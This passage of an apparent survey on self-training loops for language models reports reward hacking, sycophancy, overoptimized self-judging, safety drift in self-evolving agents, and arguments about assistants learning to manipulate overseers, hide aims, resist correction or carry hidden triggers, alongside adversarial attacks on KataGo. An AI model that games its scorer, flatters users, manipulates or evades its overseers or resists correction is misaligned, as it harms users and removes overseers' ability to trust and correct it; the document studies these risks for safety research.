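h_new = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and an answer's position in a list, without significantly lowering general accuracy. It did not work well for *sycophancy*, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. These two biases seem too entangled with other features to remove along one direction.

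Correcting one bias in a reward can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a leading reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Their explanation is that length and confidence both carry some information about quality, so when the reward no longer favors length, training pushes harder on confidence.

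They also prove that testing the scorer on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this. A repair that works, one that shifts the bias and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on that set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The damage appears only in the different answers that the trained model writes. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They advise checking what best-of-N or training selects, from at least two starting models, and tracking several biases at once.

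In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from the literature on reasoning. A scorer's accuracy on benchmark pairs may not match how well it guides best-of-N, and many scorers get worse on unfamiliar topics, harder questions or new formats. Each round of distillation changes what the model writes, so a scorer validated before the first round has not strictly been validated for the second.

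Sycophancy shows where such biases come from. Shapira and colleagues define it as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, such as that breaking into a neighbour's wifi is legal because the signal reaches the user's living room. If human raters favour agreeable answers, the reward model learns this preference and optimization amplifies it. The researchers found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and predicted which way behaviour moved.

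Average scores can mislead here too. A scorer may give corrections higher scores on average but still give its few highest scores to flattering answers, so mild optimization reduces sycophancy and strong optimization increases it. The effect nearly disappears when the base model states the facts so reliably that almost none of its drafts agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. To use it, the developer must know about the bias in advance and be able to detect it.

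### Models that reward themselves

A separate scorer costs money to train and is usually frozen while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta proposed letting one model do both jobs, so that the judge would improve along with the writer. They started from Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on a small set of human examples of both answering and judging. Each round then had four steps:

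1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model, given a written marking scheme, scores each answer from 0 to 5.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result writes and judges in the next round.

The training pairs train the model only to answer, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. Its judging did improve, at least when measured against human rankings of other models' answers.

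| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The answers also more than doubled in length over the two rounds. AI judges of that period tended to rate long answers higher, so part of the rise in the win rate may reflect that bias rather than better answers. Yuan and colleagues left safety for later work.

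*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from an overlapping team, trains the judge directly. The model produces several verdicts on the same answer and then, in a third role, decides which verdict is better. Those choices become DPO pairs for judging. The method also prefers the shorter of two answers with similar scores. Starting from Llama 3 8B, which won 22.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, the researchers ran four rounds with and without the extra role:

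| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Meta-rewarding was still improving in the fourth round, when ordinary self-rewarding had almost stopped. Longer answers don't explain these gains, because answer length stayed about the same. However, the outside judge was also a language model, and the prompts tested general helpfulness.

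A variant called CREAM (2024) addresses unreliable self-judgement by having the current model and the previous round's model both rank the answers. Training relies on the preferred answer where the rankings agree and weakens the preference where they disagree. CREAM did better than ordinary self-rewarding on reasoning benchmarks. The check works well against random errors, which rarely repeat from one round to the next, but it misses blind spots that both models share. If both rate film dialogue too highly, their rankings will agree, and the method will treat that agreement as a sign of reliable data.

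### What is independent when both roles share weights

A judge is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the writer. When both roles use the same weights, only the prompt and the task differ. The judge is given a finished answer and a marking scheme, while the writer has to commit to its first words before the rest of the answer exists.

Self-judgement can be enough to correct lapses in behaviour. A model may comply with the wifi request because the user made it begin with "Sure", then correctly identify the response as help with a break-in when it judges it. ThinkSafe relies on this difference between responding and judging, and STAIR's model became safer by GPT-4o's scoring even though it had scored all of its own search results. Self-judgement is much less useful against errors of understanding, which are the most likely to form a blind spot. If the model wrote the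 hacking guide because it misclassified the film scene as harmless fiction, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges the guide.

Liu and colleagues' survey similarly reports that, among scorers that write out their judgements, how well they judge closely tracks how well the underlying model reasons, especially in maths and coding. A model is therefore likely to be least reliable as a judge on the problems it has most trouble solving.

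Models also tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by two other models and people 73.5% of the time, and it rated its own higher than human judges thought they deserved. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for it rose or fell accordingly. Reward models show a weaker form of this bias. Fein and colleagues cite an analysis in which reward models ranked text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

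A scorer's bias toward familiar text does little harm when all eight drafts come from the same model, since it applies to all of them. It matters more when the drafts differ in style. A model judging its own drafts may favour the most typical ones, and in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments the student models' most confident answers were more often unsafe.

Another company's model is a more independent judge, but not a fully independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different developers and designs. Stronger judges aren't necessarily worse, since they make fewer mistakes, but approval from two of them provides less assurance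 than their separate error rates suggest.

### Rising scores without any training

Overoptimization can happen without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a language model edit essays over several rounds. One copy of the model judged each essay with a score and comments, another revised it in response, and the judge then scored the revision. The judge's scores kept rising while human ratings of the same essays levelled off or fell.

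The writer adapted to the judge's comments in its context, without any change to its weights. The gap was smaller with a more capable model and larger when the writer and judge shared a conversation history, which made the two roles less independent.

*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found a related effect in translation, constrained writing and maths. Repeated self-refinement made the text more fluent, but it also widened the gap between the model's rating of its work and the actual quality. Accurate external feedback reduced this gap. A critique-and-revision search can therefore be overoptimized before a developer distils anything, and training on the final revisions would carry that overoptimization into the weights. Choosing the number of revisions by the model's own score is therefore risky.

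### A flaw that survived search and retraining in Go

The most thoroughly studied blind spot in a loop of search and distillation is in Go programs. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is trained much like AlphaZero. The final score of a game is always right, but during play the search relies on the network's estimate of who is winning, which is a learned scorer like any other.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It first won by making KataGo end the game too early, and a simple rule stopped this. They then trained a new opponent, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

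The opponent plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo only gradually. The opponent still won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, when each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the opponent's strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

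From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to remove the flaw by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attack soon failed almost completely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained opponents. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the Tseng and McLean study published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

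| KataGo's defence | Positions examined per move | Games the ring attack won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
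| A transformer trained from scratch | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence most closely resembles repeated safety training. In each round, KataGo trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained until it could win again. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, usually more than 95% of the time. After nine rounds, the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender.

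The defence still had some value. Another attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained separately against the final version, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so retraining and search together nearly always beat it. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them once they were known and fixed. But every attacker in the nine rounds used some version of the ring. People see these versions as minor variations and can easily learn to defend against them, whereas KataGo's network had to learn them almost one by one.

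Tseng and colleagues tentatively suggest that self-play causes the failure. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would create, so it can learn a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly for rings. KataGo's developer gives a compatible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Ring fights vary enormously and are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn the general rule.

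The parallel with safety training is fairly direct. A model that writes its own training answers seldom produces the unusual cases on which its scorer fails, so the scorer has few chances to be corrected. Unlike KataGo, a safety scorer also never gets a final result that shows it was wrong. But the Go attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while training their attack, which people attacking a commercial chatbot usually can't do. KataGo remained superhuman in ordinary games throughout, just as a safety-trained model may do well on ordinary requests.

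*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has since made some progress by combining the usual network layers, which process small regions of the board, with transformer layers, which can relate distant stones. On 24 games from the original attack, this cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. Both designs learned from human games, so self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness, although rings are probably rare in human games too. Ju and colleagues tested only on recorded games from the old attacker, and the earlier defences also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker.

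KataGo's own training run switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. Its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient, but their announcements include no results against ring attacks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games against such an attack.

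## The dispute over whether distillation can preserve alignment

In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, designed a loop of search and distillation called *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA). He designed it for tasks that nobody could judge unaided, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Unlike KataGo's games, these tasks have no final score to learn from. IDA is meant to make a model more capable in every round while keeping it *aligned*, which for Christiano means that the model tries to do what its overseers want. Critics doubt that alignment can survive repeated distillation.

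### How the loop works

Each round turns one assistant into a better one:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a person and A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. Amplify gives the person many copies of the assistant to work with. Suppose the question is whether a film script about breaking into a neighbour's wifi would work as real instructions. The person might ask one copy to list the technical steps in the script, another to check whether those steps would work on a real router, and a third to identify what is missing, and then reach a verdict. Distill trains a new assistant to give that verdict directly. In the next round the person works with copies of the new assistant and can take on harder questions.

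If the person uses two copies per round and A[0] contributes nothing, A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates a team of three, and A[n] imitates a team of 2^n − 1. After 20 perfect rounds, the model imitates a team of more than a million people.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the loop as very similar to expert iteration, except that it has no external objective. Instead, the way the person splits up questions and combines the replies implicitly defines a good answer. They tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding where a number ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 64 repetitions splits into two about 32. The network learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the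 other network needed tens of millions of correct answers.

A hand-written program played the person in these tests, and it always split the questions correctly. The results are evidence that the loop can be stable, but they don't show whether it preserves anyone's intentions. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained network need not follow the steps it learned from and may find shortcuts. This makes it fast, but an overseer who approved every step has not approved what the network does.

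The argument for IDA has the form of a proof by induction. The first assistant must be aligned. Amplify must turn copies of an aligned assistant into an aligned team, and Distill must turn that team into a single assistant without introducing new aims.

### Why errors might not build up

The overseer in IDA is at least as capable as the assistant in training, because the assistant is learning to imitate it. When a model rewards itself, the judge has no such advantage. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano compares the plan to breeding a docile animal slightly smarter than people, which then helps to breed a slightly smarter one, so that no overseer has to supervise something far more capable than itself.

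Amplification makes occasional failures more common, however. If an answer relies on ten copies and each has a 1% chance of behaving badly, at least one does so 9.6% of the time. Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*. Three copies discuss each decision, propose an action each and vote on the proposals. If two good copies always prevail over a bad one and the copies fail independently, the failure rate falls from ε to

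3ε² − 2ε³

or from 1% to about 0.03%. The table shows what happens if every answer combines ten decisions, one bad decision spoils the answer, and distillation copies the result exactly.

| Invented example | Failure rate at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Vote on each decision | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| Vote on each decision | 5% | 7% | 13% | 39% |

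With these numbers, errors shrink from round to round if the failure rate is below about 3.5% and grow if it is higher. Whether errors compound therefore depends on how good the first assistant is and how well the correction works.

Shared faults limit what voting can do, as they do with an ensemble of scorers. If all three copies fail together on 0.1% of decisions, voting can't catch those failures, and an answer built from ten decisions still fails about 1% of the time. On a prompt where each copy fails 70% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to 78%. Christiano treats failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he calls *security amplification*. Good copies must also be able to recognise each other's good answers. If they can't, the vote does no better than picking at random.

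A slight change in the assistant's goals is harder to remove by voting, so Christiano relies on *corrigibility*. *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a corrigible assistant as one that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. An assistant that pursues a slightly wrong version of someone's values has a reason to resist correction, because correction would make that version harder to pursue. A corrigible assistant may also be slightly wrong about what people want, but it knows they would prefer it to be less wrong. It therefore helps to improve its own understanding and prefers to build successors that do the same.

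Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", so small missteps during repeated training would correct themselves. He concedes that some small changes would still push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training is vulnerable to failures of that training.

The argument is most convincing for mistakes about what the overseers want. It is less convincing for mistakes that make the assistant less willing to report problems, because fixing mistakes is supposed to depend on that willingness.

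### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed every step of the induction in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

A system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. If good people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness does not affect the result. Yudkowsky imagines assistants that run for a single day and can learn algebra in that time. He asks how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced way of training neural networks, without blindly running a larger program. If they ran one, nobody on the team could tell whether it served good or bad ends.

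Christiano answers that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures inside a system. He plans to start with weak assistants free of such pressures and combine them without introducing any. He agrees that this fails if hard problems can't be broken into steps that people understand, which he regards as a question for experiment. In the comments, he said he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he described reasonable progress on easier problems in physics, but much slower progress than he had hoped.

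*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, and the commenter eric_langlois won part of it with a related objection. As a safeguard, Christiano's scheme shows each copy only a small part of the input, so that nobody can manipulate it with a cleverly written prompt. eric_langlois argued that many simple parts working together easily become able to run any program, including one that an attacker has hidden in the input. The team as a whole would then be unsafe even though each copy was safe. Limiting what each copy sees could even make the attack harder to notice.

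Yudkowsky's objection to the distillation step applies most directly to safety training. He thinks exact imitation would be a real advance, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the original. Training a model to score well doesn't ensure this, a gap he calls the *X-and-only-X* problem. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but can't easily check that it does nothing else, such as send hidden radio signals by manipulating the computer's memory.

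Exact imitation is also very hard. Imitating a particular Go master so closely that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating that master. Yudkowsky argues that the safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. A copy that is slightly less clever but otherwise identical would probably be safe, but one that people merely can't distinguish from the original could have any fault they can't detect. The next round imitates a team of these imperfect copies. Safety distillation offers only the weaker kind of assurance, such as a low KL divergence or a classifier's approval.

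Christiano agrees that exact imitation is unrealistic. He hopes instead for *informed oversight*, in which a stronger overseer can examine the assistant's internal workings and recognise when an action has a harmful side effect. He also wants training methods that look for the situations in which an assistant would behave worst. He says he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. He thereby concedes that distillation preserves alignment only with the help of tools that did not yet exist.

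Yudkowsky also doubts that training produces the aims it selects for. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people have hundreds of other goals. A learner powerful enough to imitate people closely might likewise have its own aims and be able to hide them. Christiano once suggested training a very large number of predictors and comparing them to expose the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this would make training a million times slower. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would make the idea unworkable, and by then he had become pessimistic even about versions that needed less computation.

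Christiano replies to the comparison with evolution that nothing in evolution was aimed at preventing the problem. Developers can test a model on tricky cases, inspect its reasoning and train it again. He thinks breeding for docility is a closer comparison. According to his account of MIRI's response, recorded by AI Impacts, MIRI argues that a docile animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation. Christiano doesn't see why it would need to, since each generation has to manage only the next small step.

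### Armstrong's objection

There may be no definite alignment for distillation to preserve. Armstrong (2018) argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that an AI system is normally aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence what messages people send or receive.

Let T[n] be the tasks given to A[n], and P[n] the policies it can choose among. Armstrong accepts that a developer could probably ensure that if A[n] behaves well on T[n] with P[n], so does A[n+1]. But a new round is meant to give the assistant harder tasks and more options, so the developer needs A[n+1] to behave well on T[n+1] with P[n+1]. A[n] may have behaved well only because it was unable to behave badly.

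Armstrong also describes how the loop could select for manipulation. If the person asks several copies of the assistant for a plan and takes the first acceptable one, distillation favours assistants that get their plans accepted quickly. Armstrong expects that within about four rounds the assistants would be extremely good at manipulating the person, who would depend on those same assistants to detect the manipulation. Checking for signs of corruption creates a similar pressure, since it favours assistants that look uncorrupted. In both cases the person is scoring the assistants imperfectly, and each round favours assistants that exploit the scoring errors.

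Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's work, replied in the comments that the loop is supposed to pass on corrigibility, not a set of values. Making a corrigible assistant manipulate people would probably take a larger error than making one with slightly wrong values do so. Dai added that this advantage might be an illusion.

Christiano later accepted a stricter definition of alignment. Under it, an aligned assistant takes no misaligned actions and also judges more powerful successors in a way that keeps them aligned, including in how they judge their own successors. Armstrong agreed that this property would carry over from round to round, but found it much less intuitive that a person could give it to the first assistant. The definition resolves the logical objection but not the practical one, because a developer who can see that an assistant behaves well today can still hardly observe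 how it would judge a system that doesn't exist yet.

The number of rounds also matters. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives 700 rounds is about 50%. Smaller steps make each successor easier to check but require more rounds. Christiano expects only a few large steps before the assistants understand the problem better than the people who started the loop, and he is content to leave later rounds to the assistants.

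### Where the two sides part

Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree that training makes an assistant behave well on most prompts that resemble its training data, but they disagree about the other cases. Christiano would keep training the assistant on strange situations as they arise, to correct ordinary mistakes. The assistant then has to be perfect only at avoiding irrecoverable mistakes, which it can do by staying well away from anything that might be catastrophic. Yudkowsky expects a powerful system to seek out the unusual situations in which its training gives the wrong result, so he thinks good average behavior offers little protection.

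The hardest case for Christiano is a model that misbehaves only when it sees something easy to recognise but practically impossible for its trainers to produce, such as a valid digital signature made with a key they don't have. Testing on real inputs would not reveal the problem. Christiano acknowledges this and suggests looking inside the model for signs that its behaviour depends on such a trigger, or testing it on artificial stand-ins for the trigger. These ideas are plausible, but in 2019 he presented them as research problems rather than solutions.

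Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether corrigibility lasts as a system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people could reconsider that principle once it became more intelligent, and behave in extreme, unforeseen ways. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, so that it never becomes a rule the system could examine and discard. He is less sure that it would hold in extreme situations. In the discussion of the prize, he wrote that corrigibility is probably easy enough to learn, but that this is far from certain. He was even less confident that training can prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar conditions.

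Recent work has not settled the dispute. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, thinks IDA would never produce a very powerful system but defends one idea behind it, that an assistant should judge its plans by what its overseer would approve of now. A plan to deceive the overseer fails this test, even if the overseer would be pleased once deceived. No person could check every plan the assistant considers, so the assistant needs a learned model of the overseer. Byrnes leaves open what happens when this model's judgments differ from the real overseer's.

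Max Harms proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, because any other goal gives the model a reason to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, there has been essentially no empirical work on the proposal. Christiano's central claim, that a nearly corrigible system becomes more corrigible, therefore still rests mostly on argument.

### What would count as evidence

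Researchers could test the two sides' predictions by training an assistant to leave certain side effects out of its reports, then running the loop without telling the overseers about this fault. If Christiano is right, the stronger overseers should notice the fault, the assistant should help them, and the fault should shrink with each round. If it persists, or moves to side effects that the overseers don't check, that would support Yudkowsky. This test would be more informative than observing good behaviour over a few rounds, which both sides can expect while the assistants are weak. To test Armstrong's objection, researchers could give each new assistant harder tasks and more options, and measure its behaviour before any further training.

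Christiano told AI Impacts he would watch for evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, such as a model that behaves well only to win people's trust and betray it later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. Another example would be models that learn things their overseers don't know and use that knowledge to produce bad outcomes that score well.

The strongest evidence for Christiano's view would be a worst-case failure rate that falls each round, even when attackers train afresh against each new version. KataGo failed this kind of test after nine rounds of attack and defence. However, its training loop had no overseer that could examine the network's reasoning, and nothing in it resembled corrigibility.

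## Drift, collapse and entrenchment over repeated rounds

Nobody has run Christiano's loop at the scale he had in mind, but researchers have run many simpler loops in which a model trains on its own output, including some that they ran until they failed. These loops can fail in three ways. *Drift* is a gradual change in the model's behaviour that nobody chose and the scorer doesn't measure. *Collapse* is a loss of variety, or a sudden fall in true quality, as rounds accumulate. *Entrenchment* occurs when the model learns a scorer's error as a persistent behaviour and later rounds no longer produce the alternatives that would correct it.

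The scorer's own ratings can't show a developer which of these is happening, because they can stay high or keep rising in every case. Other measurements, repeated after each round, can usually separate them:

| | Qualities the scorer ignores | True quality of what it scores | Variety of drafts | Search with a better scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Get worse | Holds steady | Little change | Still helps |
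| Collapse | Often get worse | Falls | Usually falls | Helps less and less |
| Entrenchment | Little change | One kind of failure grows | May look normal | Barely helps |

These are typical patterns, and one loop can show several. The last column matters most for entrenchment. For example, a model might write the wifi hack as a hundred different film scenes, which would pass a test of variety. A better scorer would expose the problem, because there would be no safe draft for it to pick.

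### Drift in loops that never scored safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained themselves without outside data. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and then solves them. It earns reward for problems it can learn from and for solutions that are correct when the code runs. The table shows how four Qwen2.5 models responded to plainly harmful requests before and after this training.

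| Model | Safe on HarmBench | Safe on HEx-PHI | Safe on SALAD-Bench | Refused to write malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

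Every score fell, and the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the models' self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short stage of safety training afterwards raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

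They saw the same direction of change in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on machine-generated planning tasks, and in SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before this training and 55.3% after. In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. The original agent refused, but the trained one went ahead. The test had only 140 cases, and the results varied by category. Unsafe actions on phishing websites rose from 18% to 71%, while those involving reCAPTCHA checks fell from 44% to 13%.

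None of these loops scored safety, so they are a poor guide to loops that do. STAIR optimized for safety, and its models became safer in every round. The other loops are more relevant to qualities that a safety loop doesn't score. If the scorer rates only harmfulness, nothing protects honesty, willingness to help with harmless requests or clear reasoning, just as nothing protected safety in Absolute Zero.

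Shao and colleagues also found large safety losses in agents whose weights never changed. One coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote down strategies from past tasks and read them before new ones. Its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the researchers told it to treat its notes as references rather than rules, the rate rose to 66.9%. In a customer-service simulation, another agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds too freely.

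These failures come from memory, so a developer can remove them by deleting the notes, but a habit in the weights can't be removed that way. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes the cause clearer by running each agent alongside a copy that can't update itself. Agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory or tools completed more tasks in nearly every setting, but also had safety failures that their fixed copies didn't. The benchmark deliberately searches for such failures, so its results don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

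Shao and colleagues also report that an automatic optimizer redesigned a coding agent's workflow to raise its coding score. The new workflow used run-time search, writing three solutions and then combining them or choosing among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which is often the most harmful one when the request is malicious. Best-of-3 does the same when its scorer ignores safety, and distilling its choices would put that preference into the weights.

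### Drift in the language of reasoning

A loop can also change how a model writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reasoning that becomes strange or unreadable to people. It defines language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and compares two kinds of training.

Language drift provably has no upper limit when reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, because the model can write anything in its reasoning as long as the right answer follows. If a model instead learns to imitate a fixed dataset, and its fit to that dataset never gets worse, the drift has a finite limit.

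The reassuring part of this result doesn't apply to expert iteration, even if every round uses only imitation. The current model generates a new dataset in each round, so each round has its own limit, measured from text that may already have drifted. A safety scorer that evaluates only final answers doesn't correct drift in the reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. The result is weaker than it sounds because they count a model as drifting whenever its probabilities become more concentrated on particular answers than those of human text. The drift in the proof can come entirely from this concentration, with no change in the reasoning.

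In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, three small base models learned grade-school maths, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation, even when the two versions were similarly accurate. Qwen showed practically no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to find new ways of solving them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour.

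Repeated runs from the same starting model also drifted in different directions. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement were worse at following each other's reasoning than their counterparts trained by imitation. A developer therefore can't assume that another model trained from the same starting model will be a good monitor. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one dataset, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

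### Collapse onto the majority answer

The clearest collapses come from *majority voting*, a way to train on maths problems without an answer key. The model solves each problem several times, and the developer treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that reached it.

Take a problem with two possible answers, and suppose the developer perfectly distils the majority of three attempts. An answer with probability p then gets probability

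3p² − 2p³

which is the formula from Christiano's voting scheme. An answer that starts at 60% goes to 65%, 72% and 80% in three rounds and reaches 99.8% after six. An answer that starts at 40% falls to 0.2% in the same time. Whether either answer is correct never enters the calculation.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that in reinforcement learning, too, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. They note that a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the model converges geometrically on its initial majority answer. This happens because the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β). If each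 update reaches that optimum, it multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β).

He et al. extend the analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own confidence. In their experiments, with every such reward, accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

Sharpening each problem to its majority answer can explain the rise in accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on seven problems in ten and 40% of the time on the other three. Its accuracy starts at 54% and rises to 70% once it always gives its majority answer. But this theory treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why, in the worst cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, or why the number of problems matters. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while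 sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model in which each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another that pushes every answer the same way. In a language model, the shared parameter could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so problems take longer to settle on their separate answers as N grows. The shared parameter receives signal from every problem, and a small bias in it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the bias more time to take over before the problems settle.

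The bias grows only while the model is undecided. With three attempts per problem, that means while its preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ² × N × ln(0.096 / F) reached about 2.6, where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and p is the initial probability of the preferred answer. If p is 62%, collapse begins at about 500 problems when λ is 0.1 and about 125 when λ is 0.2.

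Ding also tested the idea in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was much less useful for forecasting, because predictions made from the untrained network were right no more often than always predicting collapse. A bonus for giving varied answers across a batch stopped the model from favouring one answer everywhere, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

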